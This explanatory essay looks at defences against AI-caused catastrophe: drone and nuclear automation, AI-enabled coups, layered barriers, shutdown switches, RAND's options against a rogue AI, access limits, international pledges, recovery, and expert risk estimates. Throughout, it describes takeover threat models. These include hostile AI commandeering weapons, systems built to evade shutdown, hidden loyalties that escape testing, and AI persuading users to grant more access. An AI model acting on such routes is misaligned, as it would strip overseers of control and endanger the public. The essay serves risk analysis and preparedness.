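Verification is the main obstacle to stronger agreements. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell how much of a warning assessment came from software, and no country would let a rival examine the program. Governments could still tell each other in general terms which functions they have automated. They could also adopt their own rules, such as never treating an AI's assessment as confirmation of another AI's warning. This would protect a country from accidental errors as well as from a hostile AI, even if its rivals did nothing.

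None of these rules covers conventional forces, although a nuclear war would quite possibly begin with a conventional war. An AI-controlled drone could start a crisis by attacking the wrong ship, even if people made every nuclear decision that followed.

### Drones and the rules for them

Militaries are automating their conventional forces much faster than their nuclear ones. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The Pentagon aims for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to a memo of November 30. The command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence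 secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

People would lead this command, despite its name. It is meant to build and maintain large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons, which do not necessarily choose their own targets, since many drones have a pilot on the ground. Jamming encourages militaries to make drones more autonomous, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot is useless unless it can carry on alone. A drone that needs no signal is harder for an intruder to take over remotely, but also harder for its owner to call back.

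Drones seem easier to take over than nuclear weapons. There will be many of them, they need frequent software updates, and thousands may run the same program. A hostile AI, a foreign intelligence service or a faulty update could therefore make many of them fail at once. Each drone can do far less damage than a warhead, so the harm would depend on how many were affected and how long they could keep operating.

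Governments have begun to consider how they would respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a "robot insurgency", in which an AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run infrastructure such as water and power supplies. The participants prioritised rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan drawn up before any crisis. Such an exercise can reveal gaps in a government's preparations, but it is not evidence that an AI could take control, because its designers assumed that one already had.

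International rules are at an early stage. On November 21, 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, without committing to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries had proposed negotiating a rulebook that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The conference works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, and activists blamed military powers including Russia and the United States for the weak result. Support is much wider in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto and 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

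ABC News reports that, according to activists, armed drones that can strike targets independently have been used in a few conflicts, but not widely. A binding treaty could therefore still come into force before these weapons become widespread. It would mainly restrain governments. It couldn't bind a misaligned AI, but it could limit how many weapons are available for one to take over.

### Soldiers who might refuse

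A government that wants to use its army against its own people needs soldiers who will obey. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems would need far fewer people to cooperate in a coup. The systems might be openly loyal to that leader, or someone involved in building them might give them a secret loyalty that tests failed to detect.

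Putting many military units under one AI program is dangerous partly because it replaces many separate decisions about whether to obey with one. Suppose a coup needs ten army units, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If one program with the same 90% chance of obeying controls all ten, the chance is 90%. If the units are split among programs from three developers that don't share a flaw, the chance is about 73%, which is one reason for a military to buy from several suppliers.

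Real soldiers' decisions to obey depend on one another, because units watch each other and a few refusals can spread. But refusal is not a reliable barrier. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities replaced him, and the army opened fire. Still, commanders who expect some refusals may never give the order, so the prospect of refusal can be a barrier even when nobody has to disobey.

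Forethought's argument is about misuse by human plotters, and it would hold even if every AI system did exactly what its controller wanted. A misaligned system that turned weapons against people would be disobeying the chain of command. Both dangers increase when armies replace soldiers with machines, but the obvious remedies conflict. Making weapons obey their commander unconditionally gives some protection against a misaligned AI, but it is also ideal for a commander planning a coup. The coup would be harder if weapons could refuse unlawful orders, but then somebody has to trust them to judge what is lawful.

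The conflict is smaller if machines can refuse orders only by doing nothing. A drone that may decline to fire but never choose to fire has much less power than one that can act on its own view of the law. Mass refusal would still be dangerous during an invasion, and a misaligned system could use it to leave a country undefended. Another precaution is to keep enough human soldiers in the forces that guard the capital and the government, even if machines would do the job more cheaply.

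### Rival forces and the supply of spare parts

A hostile AI with a large automated army would still have difficulty controlling a country. Drones need batteries, ammunition, repairs and replacements, and human workers currently provide nearly all of these. In 2023, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. A force that loses weapons at this rate depends on its factories, so people who could not defeat it in battle might still stop it by cutting the power or refusing to make the parts.

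Holding territory also takes far more forces than destroying things does. A well-known rule of thumb, from James Quinlivan's work in the 1990s, is that stabilising a hostile population takes about 20 security personnel for every 1,000 people. That would be nearly seven million for the United States, about five times the size of its active-duty military, and more than 160 million for the whole world. These numbers are only a rough guide, because machines that don't need sleep might each watch more people than a soldier can, and an AI that many people supported would need fewer forces. But they show that even a very large drone fleet would be far from able to control a population.

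An AI system that seized one country's weapons would still face the armed forces of the rest of the world, including those of nuclear-armed governments with strong reasons to help the country it had taken over. Human plotters are less likely to meet this resistance, because foreign governments often accept a coup as another country's internal affair.

These objections depend on conditions that could change. Rival armies would be less of a barrier if they ran on the same AI model, since one flaw might affect them all. Human workers would no longer be a barrier if machines also ran the mines, factories and repair shops. No military is close to that level of automation today, and a country could see it coming, because automating a supply chain takes years and puts many people out of work.

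## Why prevention has limits

Different barriers prevent a harmful action, detect it, interrupt it or help people recover from it. Detection helps only if someone acts on the warning. In a bank, for example, a cap on payments prevents some thefts and a monitoring team detects others. A freeze on transfers interrupts a theft in progress, and backup records let the bank reopen afterwards.

Detection alone doesn't stop an attack. An analyst who notices strange payments but has no authority to freeze the account can't keep the money from leaving. Preventive measures such as a payment cap work even if nobody is watching. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automatic limits can also act on a warning before anyone understands its cause.

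### What layers are worth

Suppose a harmful action has to get past four barriers, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is

$$0.1^4 = 0.0001$$

or one in 10,000, which is impressive for four mediocre barriers. Now add a 1% chance of a common-cause failure that defeats all of them at once:

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1^4 \approx 0.0101$$

The chance of total failure is now about one in 100. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause, so a fifth barrier of the same quality would only reduce it from 1.01% to 1.00%. Halving the chance of the common-cause failure would reduce it to 0.51%.

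Barriers against a hostile AI could fail together because they use the same model, data or cloud provider, or because their designers made the same mistaken assumption. Two officials who rely on the same AI-written briefing could be misled by the same error, and two banks that keep their backups with the same supplier could lose them at the same time. Backups failed together in March 2011 at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which had 13 emergency generators. They started as intended when an earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid, but then a tsunami flooded the site and only one kept supplying power.

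Common causes are also easy to miss in testing. Engineers can learn each barrier's failure rate fairly accurately by testing it separately a thousand times, but those tests can't detect a fault that the barriers share. Even if they tested all four together 100 times, they would have a 37% chance of missing a fault that occurs 1% of the time. Failure rates from ordinary accidents also underestimate the risk from a hostile AI, because accidents happen more or less at random but an adversary looks for weaknesses.

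### Attack and defence

An attacker may need to breach only one of the many facilities that defenders have to protect. If a country has 200 important facilities and each independently has a 99% chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all of them do is about 13%.

But a single breach rarely causes a catastrophe. To do damage on a national scale, the attacker would have to take many more actions after getting in, any of which might give it away. If it needs 20 further actions and each has a 10% chance of alerting someone, it has only a 12% chance of finishing unnoticed. So although the first calculation is a good argument that some attacks will succeed, it gives little reason to expect them to succeed on a large scale.

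Defenders would also have their own AI, and probably much more of it. The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes the hope that, if researchers solve alignment, aligned systems could fight as hard as rogue ones and the larger side would win. The post objects that this assumes people control a perfectly aligned AI, which can build other systems without any risk of them going rogue. But perfect alignment seems more than defenders need. They mainly need systems that don't fail in the same way as the attacker's, which they might not have if both sides were running copies of one model. They would also have legal access to data centres, and could search their own systems for weaknesses before anyone attacked.

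Speed is a more serious problem. People have to detect a danger, understand it, decide what to do and do it. If the damage doubles every hour, it is 32 times as large after five hours and about 1,000 times as large after ten. In practice, damage doesn't keep doubling for long, because vulnerable systems run out, but most of it could still happen before a slow response takes effect.

The best remedy is to make some decisions in advance, as stock exchanges do with automatic trading halts, but this requires defining what counts as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, officials might spend the first hours of a crisis arguing about whether it was one. Automatic responses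 are safest where a false alarm would do little harm, as with pausing trades but not launching missiles.

### When one failure disables the response to another

In May 2021, hackers attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the attack affected accounting and billing and disrupted the flow of fuel to the East Coast. The company had shut the pipeline down itself as a precaution. Drivers then rushed to fill their tanks, which worsened the shortage. Fuel was flowing again within a week.

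Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues studied this kind of dependence in a 2010 model cited by Sienicki and Sienicki. The model has two networks, such as a power grid and a communications network, in which each part of one needs a particular part of the other to work. If the connections are random and each part has four on average, a single network keeps a large connected core until about 75% of its parts have failed, but two networks that depend on each other collapse after only about 39% of the parts in one of them fail. The collapse is also sudden, so there may be little warning.

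Real infrastructure is less fragile than the model, which has no backup generators or repair crews. Later work by some of the same researchers found that the collapse becomes gradual again if few enough parts depend on the other network. This is good evidence that backups help, but it doesn't show how close any real country is to the threshold.

Failures can also spread between the economic, informational and military channels, because barriers in one often rely on another. A central bank that promises to support depositors can stop a run only if people hear the promise and believe it. Two governments in a military crisis need a working communication line to clear up a false alarm. A communications failure could therefore make a bank run and a war more likely at the same time. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a society may still have the engineers and equipment it needs but be unable to get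 them to the right place.

### The off switch

Because computers need electricity, people could often switch off a dangerous AI. Sienicki and Sienicki regard disconnecting a model on known machines as a practical and effective safeguard. But it works only if people recognise the danger in time, can reach the machines and can stop them without creating a greater hazard.

Switching off an AI system may not stop what it has started. If a company's AI has sent faulty instructions to 40 suppliers, switching it off prevents it from sending more, but the suppliers' staff and software may keep following the ones they already have. If copies of the AI are running in several countries, shutting them all down requires cooperation between organisations that may never have dealt with each other.

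Even people who could press the switch may hesitate. Let $p$ be the chance that a suspicious system is dangerous, $L$ the loss if it is dangerous and keeps running, and $K$ the cost of shutting it down. If a shutdown would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{K}{L}$$

If an AI system could cause a $1 trillion loss and shutting it down would cost $10 billion, people should shut it down once the chance of that loss exceeds 1%. If a good manual backup reduced the cost of a shutdown to $1 billion, they should do so once the chance exceeds 0.1%. Backups therefore make it easier to interrupt a dangerous system as well as to recover from one.

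If the company running the system is worth $50 billion, it can lose no more than that, however much harm the system causes. If a shutdown would cost it $10 billion, it has a financial reason to wait until the chance that the system is dangerous reaches 20%. This is a strong argument for giving someone other than the company the authority to order a shutdown.

AI companies are already building emergency shutdown switches, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. This uncertainty matters less for ordinary malfunctions, where the system isn't trying to avoid being shut down. In both cases, people have a great advantage because they physically control power supplies and data centres, but they have to use it before the system spreads to machines they don't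 know about.

### RAND's last resorts

Governments would have much worse options if an AI had spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) compares three measures with worldwide reach that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice.

| Measure | Collateral cost | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Widespread damage to power supplies and other infrastructure, and a risk of nuclear retaliation | How much of the equipment the AI relies on would fail |
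| A global internet shutdown | Loss of essential services and severe economic damage | Whether a complete shutdown is possible; it would also contain the AI without removing it |
| Special-purpose AI that competes with the rogue system or removes it | Less damage to infrastructure, but people might lose control of this AI too | Whether an AI under human control could defeat one without such limits |

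Vermeer concludes that none of them is likely to be reliable. The third seems somewhat more promising but is highly speculative. Any such measure would also have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to keep fighting it. A country that had destroyed its own power grid and communications would be in a very weak position if the AI survived.

These conclusions apply only to the narrow, extreme case Vermeer assumed, in which an AI was already spreading worldwide and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer excluded local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the system. The study is therefore good evidence that waiting until an AI had spread would be a very bad plan, though only weak evidence that it would be unstoppable. Vermeer favours preparation partly because countries that had agreed on a response beforehand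 could coordinate many local actions, which might work better and do less damage than one drastic action by a single government.

RAND's exercise about a "robot insurgency" shows how much there is to prepare. Smith and colleagues ran it four times in 2025 with a total of 50 participants, including 17 current or former American officials. In the first half of the scenario, a cyberattack by an unknown attacker had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

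The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed, and the responses were incompatible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a possible conflict near Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks as fast as possible. Wrongly blaming China could have made an enemy of the country whose help they needed most. So they looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

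They also didn't know which machines the government could shut down separately, or what the side effects would be. Some wanted to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. A two-hour exercise can't predict how a real government would behave, but these questions are much easier to answer before an emergency than during one.

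### Limiting what an AI can reach

Preventing an AI from gaining so much reach would be better than fighting it afterwards. Researchers disagree about which abilities could lead to a loss of control and how strong those abilities would have to be. Stix and colleagues therefore suggest that governments and companies restrict the circumstances in which a system operates, which they can do without resolving that disagreement.

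They start with the deployment context, meaning where people use a system and for what. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps the same army choose targets. They classify critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as high-stakes settings, and would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

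The other limits apply to access, which covers both affordances, such as an internet connection or an email account, and permissions, which determine what the system may do with them. For example, an AI might have access to a social media site but permission only to read posts. The rule for both is to give a system no more than its task requires.

These limits are useful because they work the same way against a misaligned system, a malicious user and an honest mistake. They protect less against bad advice, and Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might persuade users to grant them more access.

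The bigger problem is that limits make an AI less useful, so companies that accept them may lose business to rivals that don't. Axios reports that leading AI companies are under pressure from investors to build quickly. Stix and colleagues expect such economic and strategic pressures to weaken the limits over time, even if people are careful at first.

They think society will then enter a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could obtain, everything it needs to cause a loss of control. Either misalignment or a simple malfunction could then trigger that loss. They argue this would probably happen eventually, since nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction.

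Whether a loss of control eventually becomes likely depends heavily on whether the risk declines. A steady 1% risk each year adds up to 63% over a century. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. Industries such as aviation have reduced their risks over decades by studying accidents, which was possible because each accident left nearly everyone in the world alive to learn from it. Stix and colleagues' definition of loss of control also includes events that cause as little as about $1.4 billion in damage. Their argument is therefore a good reason to expect some very expensive accidents, but a much weaker one to expect a catastrophe.

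Commercial pressure would matter less if every competitor faced the same limits. National laws can impose the same limits within one country, but countries also compete with each other.

### What countries have promised

Six countries and ten AI companies signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris on November 9, 2026. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but that there are no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak.

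France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The declaration is a diplomatic statement, according to Government.nl (2026), so a signatory that did nothing would not be breaking a treaty.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The call is not binding, but its deadline will make it obvious if governments fail to agree, and the UN includes both the United States and China.

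Britain hopes to win G20 support for a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the group in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) had reported after the Paris meeting that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*). It is still only a proposal, and even if countries adopt it, it would probably not be legally binding, because G20 declarations normally aren't.

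None of these three measures is binding. The binding rules come from individual governments and the European Union. Stix and colleagues mention a Californian law that requires developers to report loss-of-control incidents, and European rules that require developers to assess and reduce the risk. Such laws can also apply to companies that stayed out of the Paris Call. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) say in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* that it is uncertain how much these laws help.

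Voluntary agreements may still help countries share warnings about serious incidents. A country gives up little by sharing a warning and may protect itself too, since an accident that starts in one country could harm all of them. Agreeing to hold back a profitable technology is a much bigger sacrifice, and each country has a reason to wait for others to do it first. The promises about warnings therefore seem more likely to survive a crisis than any future promise to limit AI itself.

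### Recovery

A power company has to restore electricity whether a storm, a criminal or an AI cut it off. Backups, manual operation and rehearsed plans are therefore useful even if nobody knows what caused the damage, and a country can adopt them without the agreement of other countries.

In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and restored it by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. As companies automate, they become less likely to have either the controls or the skills, because staff forget skills they don't use and spare equipment seems wasteful when nothing goes wrong.

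Backups also have to be separate from the systems they protect. In 2017 malicious software spread through the network of Maersk, a shipping company. Maersk had about 150 copies of the records that controlled access to its network, but they were all connected, and the software wiped every copy except one in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days while staff did much of the work by hand. The attack cost the company up to $300 million, and without the power cut the recovery would probably have taken much longer.

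Some strategists want such preparation to be central to national policy on AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience is part of competing successfully in AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* likewise argues for stopping harm at its target, because this would also protect people from a criminal or a hostile state with a powerful AI.

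Recovery affects existential risk as well as the harm a disaster does. Raising the chance of avoiding an existential outcome after a catastrophe from 95% to 97.5% would halve the existential risk from catastrophes. Halving the number of catastrophes might not reduce that risk at all if society would have recovered from the ones prevented. Everyday safeguards could easily prevent mainly these recoverable catastrophes, because they are mostly designed for familiar accidents.

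But recovery also has limits. It can't bring back the dead, so it can't remedy extinction. If a hostile AI is still active, people have to interrupt it before they restore their systems, or it may regain control of them. Gradual disempowerment might never produce an emergency that triggers a recovery plan. Sienicki and Sienicki think protection against it has to be in place well beforehand, through people who can still do the work and institutions that can still take decisions back from AI.

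## How likely experts think these outcomes are

How much a society should spend on barriers and backups depends partly on how likely the disasters are. Published estimates range from well under 1% to nearly 100%, partly because people disagree about the risk and partly because they are estimating different things.

### What the number means

The probability of a catastrophe caused by AI has to be a degree of belief. Someone who puts it at 5% is as confident of a catastrophe as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of 20 balls. An insurer can give a house a 0.3% chance of burning down this year because about three in every thousand similar houses burn down each year, but there are no similar worlds in which to count AI catastrophes.

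Probability estimates like these can be tested across many forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of a hundred separate events, about five should happen. We learn much less from a single event. If 2070 arrives without a catastrophe, that would barely favour a forecaster who had put the risk at 0.1% over one who had put it at 5%, because they would have given that outcome chances of 99.9% and 95%.

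The public estimates of the chance of AI "doom" that Axios collected in September 2026 vary widely and don't all refer to the same outcome. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99.99%, Elon Musk at about 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%. Yann LeCun, who runs AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people use the word to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who says 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

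Carlsmith has defended giving numbers anyway, because a phrase like "significant risk" hides disagreements that a number exposes. Carpenter and colleagues object more fundamentally that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the possible outcomes are unknown, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI. By contrast, regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to look for it. The objection seems strong against detailed breakdowns of AI risk. It is weaker against a broad question, such as whether AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, because people could recognise the answer even if they had never imagined the cause.

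A rough estimate can also be enough to make a decision. If a shutdown is justified whenever the risk exceeds 1%, someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 20% should both order it.

### Multiplying the steps of an argument

Carlsmith made the best-known calculation in a report released in April 2021. He divided the argument that an existential catastrophe will happen by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events, to estimate the same probabilities.

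| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands the uses of power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 25% |
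| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95 \approx 0.05$$

or about 5%. This is now a historical figure, because by May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

The fourth step is close to the threshold for a catastrophe used so far, so the product of the first four estimates is roughly the risk of a catastrophe. Carlsmith's estimates give a 13.5% chance of trillion-dollar damage, and the superforecasters' give 10.4%. The last two steps multiply to 38% for Carlsmith but only 2% for the superforecasters. They therefore largely agreed about the risk of a catastrophe but disagreed about whether humanity would recover. That disagreement was partly about values, since the superforecasters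 doubted that permanent disempowerment would necessarily ruin the future.

The superforecasters' 2% depends on how their estimate for the whole argument is calculated. Their figures for the six steps multiply to about 0.2%, but the group said 1% when asked about the whole argument directly. A group's figures for separate steps need not multiply to its figure for the whole. Suppose one person gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. The average for each step is 50%, which gives 25% for both steps together. But the first person's answers multiply to 81% and the second's to 1%, which average 41%. Using the superforecasters' direct answer of 1% would raise their 2% to about 10%, still far below Carlsmith's 38%.

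One of the objections critics have made to calculations like this is that the steps are correlated. Multiplying conditional probabilities allows for that in principle, but people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. The 40% for the fifth step should be an estimate for a world in which misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage that people failed to prevent. Someone who answers with today's world in mind will probably give too low a number.

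Long chains of steps can also lower the estimate, because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 90% for a step can't get more than 53% from six steps, however strong the argument is. The same habit raises the estimated risk when people estimate the chance of a safe future instead. If safety also requires six things to go right, this person can't put its chance above 53%, or the risk below 47%. Using fewer steps doesn't remove the problem, because a single broad question can hide how many things have to happen.

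The six steps leave out other routes to the same outcome. People might deploy a dangerous system by accident, for example, or a system that lacks some of the listed abilities might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore treated 5% as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two. The calculation also excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

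The largest disagreement over the report remains even when the argument is reduced to three steps. Carlsmith gave those steps probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, gives them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. Soares expected a sufficiently capable AI to invent technology, such as nanotechnology, that would give it an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. Soares considered making a lot of money on the stock market a different and much smaller matter. Carlsmith replied that without such inventions, or an unlimited ability to hack computers, it is harder to tell a convincing story about takeover through persuasion, economic productivity or captured conventional weapons. The 77% is therefore a very high estimate of the total risk, but poor evidence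 about the risk from finance, influence or military force.

### Surveys and tournaments

Surveying many people is the simplest method, but their answers depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Many of these researchers had probably never estimated this probability before.

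Forecasting tournaments give people more time and a reason to think carefully. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had superforecasters and specialists make forecasts, exchange arguments and try to change one another's minds. One question was about AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters | Specialists in AI risk |
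|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The interview also raises the possibility that such numbers are inflated because the subject is so hard to think about. Someone who wants to say "extremely unlikely" may choose 1% without considering much smaller numbers, such as one in 10,000.

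Neither group is clearly more trustworthy. Superforecasters have better records, but mainly on shorter-term and more familiar questions. Specialists know more about AI, though many chose the field because they were worried about it. Both groups in the tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, and the superforecasters did so by more. This is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figures, but they could be wrong about AI's abilities and still be right that society would contain the damage.

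The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists tournament questions that will have answers by 2030, such as how many international health emergencies will have each killed at least 10,000 people. Both groups expected about two. The answers should show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk, but they won't show directly who is right about 2100.

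More discussion doesn't seem to settle the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The developments that would most change the worried group's minds were mainly about alignment research. The sceptics were more interested in whether AI would help to develop lethal technologies or be seen to seek power in harmful ways. Evidence that mattered a lot to one side might therefore barely change the other's view. The two groups disagreed less over longer time horizons, so some of their disagreement was about how soon the danger would arrive.

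The same institute now runs LEAP, a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records a correction to the panel's early results. The error concerned a question that asked panellists to predict how others would later judge AI progress, not what they themselves thought would happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters both came to expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040. They rated the effect on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. These ratings don't estimate risk, because a large effect need not be harmful. The panel answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so its expectations may have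 changed.

### What 272 experts said about the next five years

The most detailed recent estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study published in June. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Over three rounds in September, October and November 2025, the experts answered questions about harm up to 2030.

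The 272 experts worked in 37 countries, but 79% came from Europe or North America. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 20% of them completed the survey. Other participants volunteered. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. The survey had three rounds, and 214 experts finished all of them.

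The study covered 24 kinds of risk. Experts estimated the severity only of those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. The next level down, "severe", covered up to a million deaths or losses of $100 million to $10 billion, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion fitted neither level.

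Experts did this for two futures. In one, governments and organisations continue as they are. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the risks closest to finance, influence, military force and hostile AI:

| Risk | Existing practices | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
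| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These numbers are very high for a five-year period, partly because the threshold is low. Losses of $100 billion count as a catastrophe, so Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, would qualify. The tournament's figures for 2030 were far lower, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but an event had to kill about 800 million people to count. Saeri and colleagues make the same comparison and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

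The categories are also broader than their names suggest. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI as a tool. One expert pointed out that AI-enhanced drones had already killed people in Ukraine, and guessed the number at between 1,000 and 100,000. "Dangerous capabilities" includes misuse, misalignment and accidents. Only the category for AI pursuing its own goals is mainly about misalignment, and an AI can pursue its own goals without being hostile in the sense used here. "False or misleading information" covers errors that AI spreads inadvertently, while deliberate influence campaigns have a separate category.

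The experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes, and especially about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, which have no historical record on which to base an estimate. On misalignment, one expert expected that by 2030 AI would do 40–80 hours of engineering work by itself, and thought undetected misalignment quite likely to end in disaster. Another thought any harm would come from human values built into a model, not from the model's own goals. The average for dangerous capabilities has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, but this measures uncertainty about the average, not the spread of the experts' answers. A few very high answers can also raise an average substantially. If nine people say 2% and one says 90%, the average is nearly 11%.

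It would be a mistake to combine the 24 figures. Experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm under existing practices. If these were 18 independent risks of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

$$1-0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

But the headings overlap a great deal, so one disaster could count under several. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn against inferring it.

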